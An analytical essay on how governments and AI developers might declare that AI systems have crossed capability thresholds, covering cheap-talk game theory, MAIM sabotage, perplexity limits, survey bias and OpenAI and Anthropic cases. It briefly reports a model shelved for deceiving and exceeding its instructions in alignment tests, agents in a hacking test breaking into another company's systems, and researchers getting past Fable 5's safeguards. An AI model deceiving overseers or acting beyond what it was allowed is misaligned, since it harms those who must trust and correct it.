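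Another state can more easily use a declaration than a score to decide when to strengthen its defences. State B could settle months ahead that if State A declares that its AI systems have crossed a cybersecurity threshold, the operators of State B's power grid will install all outstanding security updates within a week. Nobody would have to work out on the day whether a score of 71 was alarming. IFP, a think tank in Washington, wants carefully set thresholds for automated AI research partly because people who disagree about how far automation will go might still agree on what to do if it reaches a given threshold.

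### Why an exact figure is hard to believe

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if making it carries no direct penalty and nobody can check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that a sensible listener can in effect learn from such a statement only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The closer the two sides' interests, the more the listener can learn.

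We can apply this to a declaration by placing State A's capability on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. State A knows the value, *x*. State B hears a message and makes an estimate, *y*, which determines how much it spends on its defences. State B's loss is the squared error, (*y* − *x*)², so its best estimate is the average of the values that remain possible. State A wants the estimate to be too high by *b*, perhaps to deter an attack, so its loss is (*y* − *x* − *b*)². Both states know *b*.

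Let *b* be 0.1, and suppose State A may announce any number. If State B took the number at face value, State A would announce 0.6 when its true figure was 0.5. State B expects this and subtracts 0.1, so State A announces 0.7 instead. State B then subtracts 0.2, and so on. The two states never reach a point where State A would announce the true figure and State B would be right to accept it.

Now allow only two messages, "low" and "high", with a cut-off at *c*. On hearing "low", State B estimates *c*/2, the middle of the lower range. On hearing "high", it estimates (1 + *c*)/2. For the cut-off to hold, a State A sitting exactly on it must not care which message it sends, since otherwise its neighbours on one side would switch. Its preferred estimate, *c* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two estimates:

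*c* + *b* = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = ¼ + *c*/2

This gives *c* = ½ − 2*b*, or 0.3 when *b* is 0.1. State B's two possible estimates are then 0.15 and 0.65. If State A is at 0.25, it would like State B to estimate 0.35. Saying "low" makes State B's estimate 0.20 too low for State A, and saying "high" makes it 0.30 too high, so State A does better by telling the truth. The only exaggeration available is much larger than the 0.1 it wants.

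When *b* reaches ¼, the cut-off falls to zero and the "low" range disappears. At that value and above, even the weakest state would say "high", so State B learns nothing from the statement.

One believable word can greatly reduce State B's error. With no message, State B's average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, calculate that with two possible messages and *b* at 0.1, the error is 37/1200, or about 0.031, a reduction of 63 per cent.

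More than two messages are possible if *b* is small. Dean (2017) derives the condition in *Cheap Talk*, a set of Columbia University lecture slides, by applying the same indifference rule at every cut-off. Each range has to be 4*b* wider than the one below it. If the narrowest has width *w*, the widths of *N* ranges add up to *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. That total has to be 1 and *w* has to be positive, so 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* must be less than 1.

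| How much higher State A wants to appear | Most messages State B can believe | Cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None |

Two close allies could thus exchange something like a five-point scale, while moderately suspicious rivals are limited to yes or no.

When a capability is dangerous, a government may well prefer to look weaker than it is. If State A wants to appear 0.1 lower than its true level, the cut-off moves to ½ + 2*b*, or 0.7, so "not crossed" covers the bottom 70 per cent of the scale and "crossed" only the top 30. Whether State A wants to look stronger or weaker, it would rather not send the more precise message.

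The derivation implies that the two governments can't choose the cut-off for a declaration. Suppose their text puts Level 3 at 0.5 and State A wants to appear 0.1 lower than it is. If State B takes the text literally, it estimates 0.25 on hearing "not crossed" and 0.75 on hearing "crossed". A State A at 0.55 wants to pass for 0.45, which is nearer to 0.25, so it falsely declares "not crossed". Any State A between 0.5 and 0.6 does the same. State B then adjusts its estimates, which gives states up to 0.65 a reason to declare "not crossed" too, and the cut-off in practice moves towards 0.7, even if the treaty annex still puts it at 0.5. Dean remarks that the content of a signal is meaningless in these models, and that the players could use the names of football teams.

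The theory of cheap talk gives a reason to make a statement coarse, but not to put the threshold where the danger is. That placement is justified only if State A loses something by lying.

### What the model leaves out

The model describes a single exchange in which lying has no consequences. In practice it often would, because governments deal with one another for decades, and if State B catches a state in a false "not crossed", it will trust that state's later declarations less. This should discourage lying most when the capability threshold is modest. A government that expected its next system to give it a decisive lead might not care much about its credibility the year after.

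Penalties for lying partly undermine the case for coarse statements. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2009) adds a direct penalty for lying to the model. On a scale with a top end, weak senders then reveal exactly where they stand, while the strongest all send the same top message. If senders wanted to look weaker, the pattern would reverse, and the weakest would all send the same message. If two governments could make the penalty large enough, State B could believe quite detailed figures, and a bare yes or no would throw information away.

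State B also has to know what State A wants. A government may try to look formidable to its enemies and harmless to its regulators at the same time, and if State B doesn't know which motive is stronger, it can't tell whether the statement overstates or understates State A's capability. In the model, State A knows its own capability, but the error rates of real tests make that doubtful.

In some extensions of the model, messages can convey more information. Blume and colleagues show that a slightly unreliable channel can do better than a perfect one. If about one message in 126 arrives garbled, State B can't be sure that a low message was meant, so it reads the message as somewhat higher. This suits a sender who wants to look stronger, and it leaves room for a third range even when *b* is 0.1. But the error falls only from 37/1200 to 36/1200, which hardly justifies making a channel unreliable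 on purpose. They also describe Krishna and Morgan's finding that several rounds of two-way conversation nearly always convey more information than one message does. Two governments with a standing dialogue could easily try that.

Dean's result is less encouraging: an outcome in which declarations are ignored is always possible. If State B ignores declarations, State A has no reason to make them carefully, so State B is right to ignore them.

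### What "not crossed" hides

Suppose State B does listen, and that the line really is at 0.7. A state at 0.69 and a state at 0.05 both declare "not crossed". If each gains 0.02 a month, the stronger will cross within about two weeks and the weaker in a little under three years. State B would want to prepare quite differently for the two, but without other information it has to treat both as being at about 0.35.

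A state learns little more from a series of declarations than from one. If State A declares "not crossed" in January and July and "crossed" the following January, State B knows that State A crossed the threshold in the last six months, but not whether it had been approaching gradually for years or had jumped most of the way in a week.

The pace of AI progress can change a good deal without any system crossing a threshold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its general capability index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. If a government had declared "not crossed" for some distant threshold throughout those four years, its declarations would not have shown the change. IFP considers it possible that automated research could produce weekly, or even daily, jumps as large as the one Claude Mythos made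 in cybersecurity. At that speed, a declaration of "not crossed" would give other states hardly any warning.

### How a rival may react to "crossed"

A declaration of "crossed" is more informative and may frighten people. It tells State B that the capability is achievable, which removes one reason not to try building it. In a rough parallel, two weeks after Hiroshima in 1945, Stalin set up a high-level committee to speed up the Soviet bomb project. Soviet spies had known about the American project for years, but proof that the weapon worked made the matter urgent.

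State B might also try to stop State A. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that no great power will tolerate a rival building AI that could dominate it, and that such projects are already easy to sabotage. The options it describes range from spying and covert cyberattacks on training to physical attacks on data centres. The three call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They hope the threat alone will discourage states from racing for dominance. Under MAIM, a declaration that State A's systems can now do AI research without human help would be close to a signal for State B to attack.

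Critics doubt that the threat would work as intended. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states can't reliably see how close a rival is, so they could strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the start of AI-driven self-improvement is too unclear to serve as a trigger and may come too late. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr question the comparison with nuclear deterrence, because nuclear threats discourage governments from firing weapons they already have, while MAIM has to stop them from building something.

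An honest declaration would ease Arnold's problem, because State B would have less need to guess. It would make an attack by mistake less likely but an attack on purpose more likely. Which effect is larger depends on whether State B would attack if it knew the truth, and the critics give some reason to think it often wouldn't. By the time State A can declare a crossing, the system exists and its weights are probably in several places, so bombing one data centre would slow State A down without removing the capability. The specimen declaration also doesn't give the weights' locations. Automated research is the main exception, because a crossing there suggests that much stronger systems will follow and that an attack could still delay them.

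The closest thing to a real test was OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached Critical, which passed quietly. Within weeks of it, the United States and China agreed to their AI dialogue and incident channel. A company's public announcement about a product it is about to sell is probably less alarming than a formal notice from a government, but the episode shows that rivals can learn a threshold has been crossed and keep talking.

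If State A declares "crossed", it could reduce tension by adding a second paragraph that describes the safeguards in place and what it plans to do next. State B would have to take that paragraph on trust too.

### A third answer and warning levels

The easiest fix is to let a state declare "cannot rule out", as developers already do. This option makes "not crossed" more reliable, and State A no longer has to announce a crossing that may not have happened.

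But State B can't tell whether the doubt comes from the system or from the testing. A model that passes half the hard tests and a model that nobody has tested properly get the same answer. A forum post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, suggests that this will get worse. Developers justify releasing models partly by pointing to tests that set an upper limit on the risk, and these are becoming scarce. If no available test is hard enough, honest testers will have to say "cannot rule out" about every strong system, and a rival will learn from the phrase only that the system is strong. State A could partly fix this by giving a reason, such as "the tests gave mixed results" or "the tests were too easy".

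A third answer also works only between fairly friendly states. In the cheap-talk model, three messages are credible only if *b* is below 1/12, or about 0.083. At 0.1, the three ranges would have to differ in width by steps of 0.4, so the two wider ones would need at least 0.4 and 0.8, a total of 1.2 on a scale that is only 1 long. A state that wanted to look weaker would say "cannot rule out" when it should say "crossed", and State B would learn to read both phrases the same way.

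Warning levels below the threshold are a more direct way to distinguish a state that is close to it from one that is far away. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", test results short of a Critical Capability Level, to give itself time to prepare. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for its first cyber level but had not reached the level, and that a model might do so in the next few months. A state could make the same kind of declaration in one line, and a rival would learn much more from it than from "not crossed".

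In the model, if State A wants to appear 0.05 lower than it is, three messages are credible, with cut-offs at about 0.53 and 0.87. The ranges these cut-offs create get narrower towards the top of the scale, where State B most needs the detail. So a warning level close to the threshold may be easier to believe than one far below it, at least from a state that wants to seem behind.

Nobody has settled how many tiers of threshold there should be. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in late 2024. The experts generally wanted different types of threshold for different purposes but were uncertain how many tiers to have, and several said it would depend on the context. They also mostly agreed that companies should publicly disclose crossing any threshold. This partly supports announcing warnings as well as crossings,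 though the survey was about companies, and the researchers admit that asking about thresholds may have made thresholds seem desirable.

Warning levels have two weaknesses. A system can skip them if it improves as suddenly as Astra seemed to. They also give a hostile State B its best chance to act, because sabotage is most useful while a system is still in training, and a warning suggests that there may be something left to stop. A government that took MAIM seriously might therefore agree to declare that a system has crossed a threshold but refuse to declare that one is getting close.

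### The second tier in health emergencies

Public health provides an example of adding a tier to a yes-or-no alarm. Under rules in force since 2007, the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after hearing from a committee of experts. For 18 years, the director-general could only declare an emergency or not declare one.

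When WHO's emergency committee met about a new coronavirus in January 2020, its members split over whether to advise declaring an emergency. In its statement, the committee complained of the "restrictive binary nature" of the decision and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. WHO declared an emergency a week later.

Fear of the reaction also delayed declarations. In June 2019, with Ebola spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the committee advised against declaring an emergency, partly because it expected other countries to close borders and restrict trade, which would hurt the people fighting the outbreak. WHO declared one a month later, when more than 1,600 people had died. Countries that report bad news can suffer for it even without a declaration. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, and within days dozens of governments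 had restricted travel from southern Africa.

Amendments to the International Health Regulations, in force since 19 September 2025, let WHO declare a second, higher tier of emergency, the "pandemic emergency". It applies when an infectious disease that already qualifies as an emergency has spread widely across countries, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause substantial social and economic disruption.

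The new tier sits above the old one, but the committee had asked for one below it. Negotiators discussed an "early action alert" for events short of an emergency, then left it out. If the January 2020 meeting took place today, the members would face much the same choice, because neither tier is meant for a threat that is serious but still uncertain. Governments copying this change for AI should check whether they are adding a level above or below the existing one. From a "Critical" level above "High", a rival can learn how bad a crossing is, but not how near the next one might be.

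WHO's experience also suggests that a milder tier might reduce alarm less than its designers hope. Other countries restricted travel from South Africa because of what its scientists had found, and would probably have done so whatever WHO called the finding.

### Stating a confidence

State A could instead keep the yes-or-no answer and attach a probability, such as "not crossed, with 90 per cent confidence". State B could use this probability directly in its own planning, and a fall from 95 to 80 per cent between two declarations would give it some idea of the trend.

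But State B can hardly ever find out whether the 90 per cent was right. Suppose that State A makes one declaration a year for ten years, always at 90 per cent, and, optimistically, that the truth about each later comes out. If three of the ten turn out to be wrong, State B may suspect that State A was overconfident, but a well-judged 90 per cent would still produce three or more errors about 7 per cent of the time. State A may also be tempted to shade the percentage, as it would any other exact figure. Broad bands such as "high" and "moderate" confidence would probably reduce that temptation, but they would turn the declaration back into one with several tiers.

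### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

The most ambitious alternative is to declare a position on a continuous scale. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training (pretraining). *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published by OpenAI's chief scientist on 22 November 2026, argues that developers should compare their models by this measure. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's "loss", and lower is better.

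According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when their loss fell to about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from 37 to 47 per cent. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which would correspond to a probability of about 50 per cent.

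Pachocki doesn't know what those capabilities will be, and adds that developers may not be testing for them yet. This is the best argument for a limit on loss. A described level such as "can guide an amateur through making a weapon" covers only the dangers somebody thought to describe, whereas a limit on loss would also apply to a capability nobody had foreseen. But because loss doesn't identify particular capabilities, a rival who heard that State A's best loss had reached 0.70 would have to guess what that meant.

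Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Such a limit is also a threshold, defined by a number instead of words. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up. These proposals are for companies, but a government could easily declare that no covered system had a loss below 0.70.

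In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thezvi welcomed perplexity as a good candidate for one tracking measure, but there are good reasons not to make it the only one.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that perplexity per token depends on how a developer cuts text into tokens. Two models might predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one developer cuts the passage into 120 tokens, its model's loss is 1.0 per token. If the other cuts it into 160, its model's loss is 0.75 per token, and that model looks far ahead. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a careless comparison would make its models look much nearer to any limit. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this, but there would still be the problem that each company measures its loss on its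 own private code.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's loss figures in return. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit: it misses much of what makes a model capable, developers could easily game it, and it would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

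A declaration based on loss can miss large gains in capability. The Rupture Brief, drawing on Kaplan's figures, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Nearly all of that difference must have arisen after pretraining. A state that declared only its loss could have reported no change when it moved from a model like GPT-4o to one like o1. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone might even lead developers down a more dangerous path.

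This objection seems strong enough to rule out basing a declaration on loss alone, though Pachocki also asked for "other measurements." Broader indices avoid the problem by scoring finished models. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. A rival would learn more about how close a state is to an automated-research threshold from the share of research done by AI than from loss.

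All of these measures give up some secrecy. Pachocki concedes that publishing OpenAI's figures shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, but decided that shared safety standards mattered more. A defence ministry might well give priority to secrecy.

Reported measurements also raise the question of whether State B should believe them. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) studies senders who report against a standard that only they can see, such as an accountant's internal estimate. A laboratory's loss on its own code is a similar standard. In the model, the sender is penalized for departing from the private standard, and even a small penalty can make reports far more informative than cheap talk, which carries no penalty. But stricter enforcement can also make reports reflect the quirks of the standard rather than the truth. If State B punished any departure from the measured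 loss, it might get a faithful report of the number but be unable to judge how that number relates to danger.

Bertomeu finds that when the two sides' interests differ moderately, a label with a number inside it does better than either alone. When their interests are close, the label alone does better. For moderately suspicious rivals, that suggests a declaration along these lines:

> No covered system has reached Level 3 in cybersecurity. The strongest covered system scores between 150 and 158 on the agreed index, compared with 141 to 149 a year ago.

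State B would learn roughly how fast State A was moving and, with enough experience of the index, could judge how far State A had left to go. It would also learn the approximate strength of State A's best system, even if State A had kept that system secret. State A might reasonably not want to reveal that much.

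## Why a declarer may describe its systems favourably

State A may also hold back a precise figure because it wants to mislead State B. A government that fears export controls or sabotage wants its AI to look weak, while one that wants to attract investment or worry a rival wants it to look strong. In practice, this preference varies with the capability, the audience and the date, although the cheap-talk model treats it as a fixed number that both states know.

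### When a declarer wants to look weak and when it wants to look strong

A declarer may be tempted to understate its systems' capabilities when crossing the threshold has immediate drawbacks. A company may have to add safeguards, postpone a release and answer questions from regulators. A government may face alarmed neighbours, or sabotage if its rival takes MAIM seriously. A declarer may also be tempted to overstate capabilities when it wants to impress investors or new recruits, who often reward strength, or hopes to deter a rival that is considering an attack.

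Much depends on which threshold the declaration is about. The last column here is a judgement, not a measurement:

| Capability | Gain from seeming to have it | Cost of seeming to have it | Likelier direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping an amateur make a biological weapon | Almost none | Public alarm, expensive safeguards | Understate |
| Breaking into well-protected computers | Sales to defenders, deterrence | Restricted release, export controls | Either |
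| Doing AI research without people | Investment, prestige | Sabotage, calls for a halt | Companies overstate, governments understate |

A government has good reason to keep quiet about a system while sabotage could still stop it, but once training is over it may want the credit. State B could therefore hear "not crossed" for years and then a sudden boast that the threshold has been crossed.

The same company can have reasons both to emphasise its systems' capabilities and to play them down. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published while Anthropic was returning two of its models to the market, the company wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws "more effectively than any other model", and that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities". The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Both statements may well be true, since the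 first describes a capability and the second a product with safeguards. But Anthropic had a commercial reason to make each of them, and a reader who saw only one would get a very different impression of what the company had built than a reader who saw only the other.

### How heavier consequences affect honesty

Suppose a developer that declares a crossing loses four weeks of sales to extra testing. If it falsely declares "not crossed" and somebody finds out, it loses the equivalent of 40 weeks of sales in fines and lost customers. Lying then pays only if the chance of discovery is below 10 per cent. If lawmakers decide that crossings are serious and require a 20-week delay, lying pays whenever the chance is below 50 per cent. With a delay of more than 40 weeks, even certain discovery wouldn't deter it.

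Heavier consequences can change an honest developer's answer as well, because so many findings are uncertain. A developer might consider it nine times as bad to clear a dangerous model as to delay a harmless one. It will then declare a crossing once it puts the chance of one above 10 per cent, where the two expected harms are equal (0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9). If the delay becomes six times as bad, the break-even point rises to 40 per cent (0.6 × 6 = 0.4 × 9). State B could previously infer from "not crossed" that the developer thought the chance was under 10 per cent. Now it can infer only that the figure was under 40 per cent, even though the tests are the same and the developer has not lied.

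Removing the consequences of declaring a crossing would make honesty easy, but a crossing would then lead to no extra protection. A partial solution is to make developers pay most of the cost of protection whatever they declare. If every very large model needed strong security from the first day of training, declaring a crossing would add little to a developer's costs. The drawback is that developers would spend a lot protecting models that turned out to be harmless.

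Competition can also reduce the consequences of admitting that a system has crossed a threshold. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a line in OpenAI's framework that reads "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In a crowded market, this gives a developer less to lose by admitting a crossing, but the admission also protects the public less.

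### The survey behind the Claude Opus 4.6 finding

A finding can be biased towards "not crossed" even when nobody means to mislead. The best-documented example is Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which called Claude Opus 4.6 "far from being able to fully automate" research and development in key fields and rated the risk of catastrophe from such automation "very low". Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

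Between March and April, METR examined the report's section on risks from automated R&D, with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. The crucial question in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45 per cent would all have chosen that answer, giving Anthropic a unanimous result that was consistent with a large risk.

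Five of the 16 first gave some other answer. Anthropic sent them direct messages to ask what they meant, and reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true, but the person still had not said "no". METR's more accurate version is that fifteen people put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

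The survey's wording also favoured low answers. Its title named the level in question, ASL-4, and staff read in the first line that their answers were one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" that level. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it reasonable to tell people what the survey was for, but suspected that this framing led them to give lower answers. Having run experiments on the subject, it also doubted that people are good at judging how AI affects their own work.

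METR's more basic objection was that full automation was the wrong thing for Anthropic to rule out. AI progress could still speed up enormously if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it had its own test results for the model. The public had also been using Opus 4.6 for months, with no credible reports that it had automated a field of research. Anthropic seems to have reached the right conclusion on inadequate evidence, and a foreign government that read only the conclusion could not have known that the evidence was inadequate.

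The outside evidence existed because Anthropic had released the model. A system that stays inside the company, such as Model 2, does not have months of public use to supply such evidence.

METR saw only summaries of the follow-up messages, though it had no reason to think the messages put strong pressure on anyone. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review under a nondisclosure agreement, but published it without redactions. METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence about the missing answer, so it dropped the complaint from an updated review, but it still recommends that people read the original.

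The follow-up messages could have biased the result even if they were all polite and neutral. For example, a company might ask 100 staff whether a model has reached a level. Thirty think it has and 70 think it hasn't, but a tenth of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. The first count for "reached" is therefore 27 + 7 = 34. The company checks with those 34, and the seven who misread the question change their answers, which leaves 27. Nobody contacts the three who wrongly ticked "not reached", so although every correction was right, the final count is lower than the 30 that checking everyone would have given.

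The remedies would take little effort and would not require Anthropic's staff to be more honest than they already were. METR suggests adding an answer option for chances below 1 per cent, including more participants and using neutral wording. A company could also follow up a random sample of the reassuring answers.

### Rewording a threshold as models approach it

A developer that can't easily change the test result may change the definition, since people rushing to release a product are good at finding reasons why a rule shouldn't apply to it. In a review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, thezvi takes threshold policies "seriously" but no longer "literally". If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, thezvi expects the company to alter the threshold or find some other way to ignore the crossing. But thezvi also expects the company to treat an obviously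 dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically falls short. The complaint is mainly that companies decide afresh each time, when if-then commitments were meant to settle the decision beforehand.

Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons two weeks before it released Mythos 5, which it placed close to that threshold but not past it. thezvi worries that the new version covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts, and leaves out other ways it might help someone make such a weapon. The timing looks suspicious, but Anthropic's explanation that the old text didn't fit the danger it had in mind is also plausible. To find out whether the rewording made a difference, Anthropic would have to judge Mythos 5 under the old text as well.

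The reply is that definitions should improve as people learn more. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI regards its original framework, written largely in December 2023, as obsolete for models that can hack on their own. It would be strange to insist on every word of a definition written before such models existed. thezvi partly agrees, because developers who could never relax a rule would never dare to write a strict one, but wants much stronger reasons for a change that comes just before a decision it would affect.

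The reply is right about revision in general, but it doesn't justify letting a state privately revise the definition the month before it makes a declaration. Two states could allow improvements and still expose self-serving changes by requiring each state to declare its status under both the old and new wording for a year after any revision. If the two answers matched, the rewording would hardly matter. If a system went from "crossed" to "not crossed" only because of the new wording, State B would see that and could ask why.

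### Two costly announcements by OpenAI

OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests that developers don't simply understate whatever they can. The company said publicly within a day that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for the model. Its own framework then required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

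It's difficult to say how much the declaration itself delayed OpenAI's work. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks because of a separate incident, in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August. OpenAI would probably have faced much of that delay whatever it declared about Astra.

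The announcement was also good publicity for what OpenAI called "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". The company planned to offer the restricted hacking features to more defenders later. Crossing the threshold delayed some sales and may have helped others, which is roughly what one would expect if a company can gain from admitting to cyber capability.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so companies evidently don't all respond to the prospect of new investors in the same way.

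OpenAI's next decision is harder to explain as marketing. On 28 September it confirmed that it wouldn't release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned an October launch and expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to do more than it was supposed to.

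Few companies would invent a story like that about their own product. But OpenAI shelved the model over how it tended to behave, and didn't announce that the model had crossed another capability threshold. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a release for safety, but only indirect evidence that it reports crossings accurately. The decision was also easier for OpenAI than it would have been for a company with a single product, since OpenAI had launched three other GPT-6 models that month.

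Anthropic has volunteered bad news too. Its August report raised a risk rating and disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological safeguards that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). thezvi was impressed by how much the company disclosed voluntarily, assuming it hadn't left out the worst. However, no rating in the report was above "low", so Anthropic hasn't yet had to publish a finding that would call its business into question.

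These cases show that developers don't always understate. They can't show how often developers are honest, because outsiders would never hear of a crossing that a company had successfully hidden. They also can't settle who should make the decision. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit for holding the model back but argues that a private company shouldn't make that choice.

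### Artificial general intelligence and the Microsoft contract

A state would be most tempted to overstate its systems' capabilities when the threshold is artificial general intelligence (AGI), because reaching it first would bring enormous prestige. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the words "most" and "valuable" can be interpreted in many ways.

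For years OpenAI had a contractual reason to declare that it had achieved AGI, and Microsoft had a reason to deny it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a term in their partnership under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Until October 2025, OpenAI's board alone decided whether that had happened, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

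The companies first tried to solve this with a financial threshold. Under a 2023 agreement that journalists uncovered the following year, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to verify than general intelligence, but they don't measure it. A useful chatbot with no competitors might earn $100 billion, while a system that outperformed humans at everything might earn little if a rival gave away an equally good one. The agreement also required only that the systems be able to generate the profits, so someone would still have had to forecast them.

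In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would also gain less from a declaration, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including those developed after AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would still end when the panel confirmed the claim, or after 2030 if that came first.

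That arrangement seems to have lasted about six months. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison infers that the clause is no longer in force, and the inference is strong. There is no sign that OpenAI ever made a formal claim for the panel to judge.

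Two companies with a great deal of money at stake and excellent lawyers first tried to define the threshold with a number, then tried having a third party judge whether it had been crossed, and finally stopped making payments depend on it. Governments might find it just as hard to agree on when a broad threshold has been crossed, and they usually trust each other less than business partners do.

The panel would have acted only after OpenAI claimed a crossing, so it could have stopped an exaggerated claim but not the concealment of a real crossing. State B fears a false "not crossed" declaration more than a false "crossed" one, so it would need a referee who could start an inquiry without waiting for State A to announce anything.

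### Why the United States forced the withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models for almost three weeks. The stated reason was not that the company had admitted to high capability, so the withdrawal does not prove that such admissions harm a developer.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and access to them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone.

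*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government feared hostile users could get past the models' safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic said that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the Amazon finding revealed a hole in the safeguards but nothing new about what Fable 5 could do.

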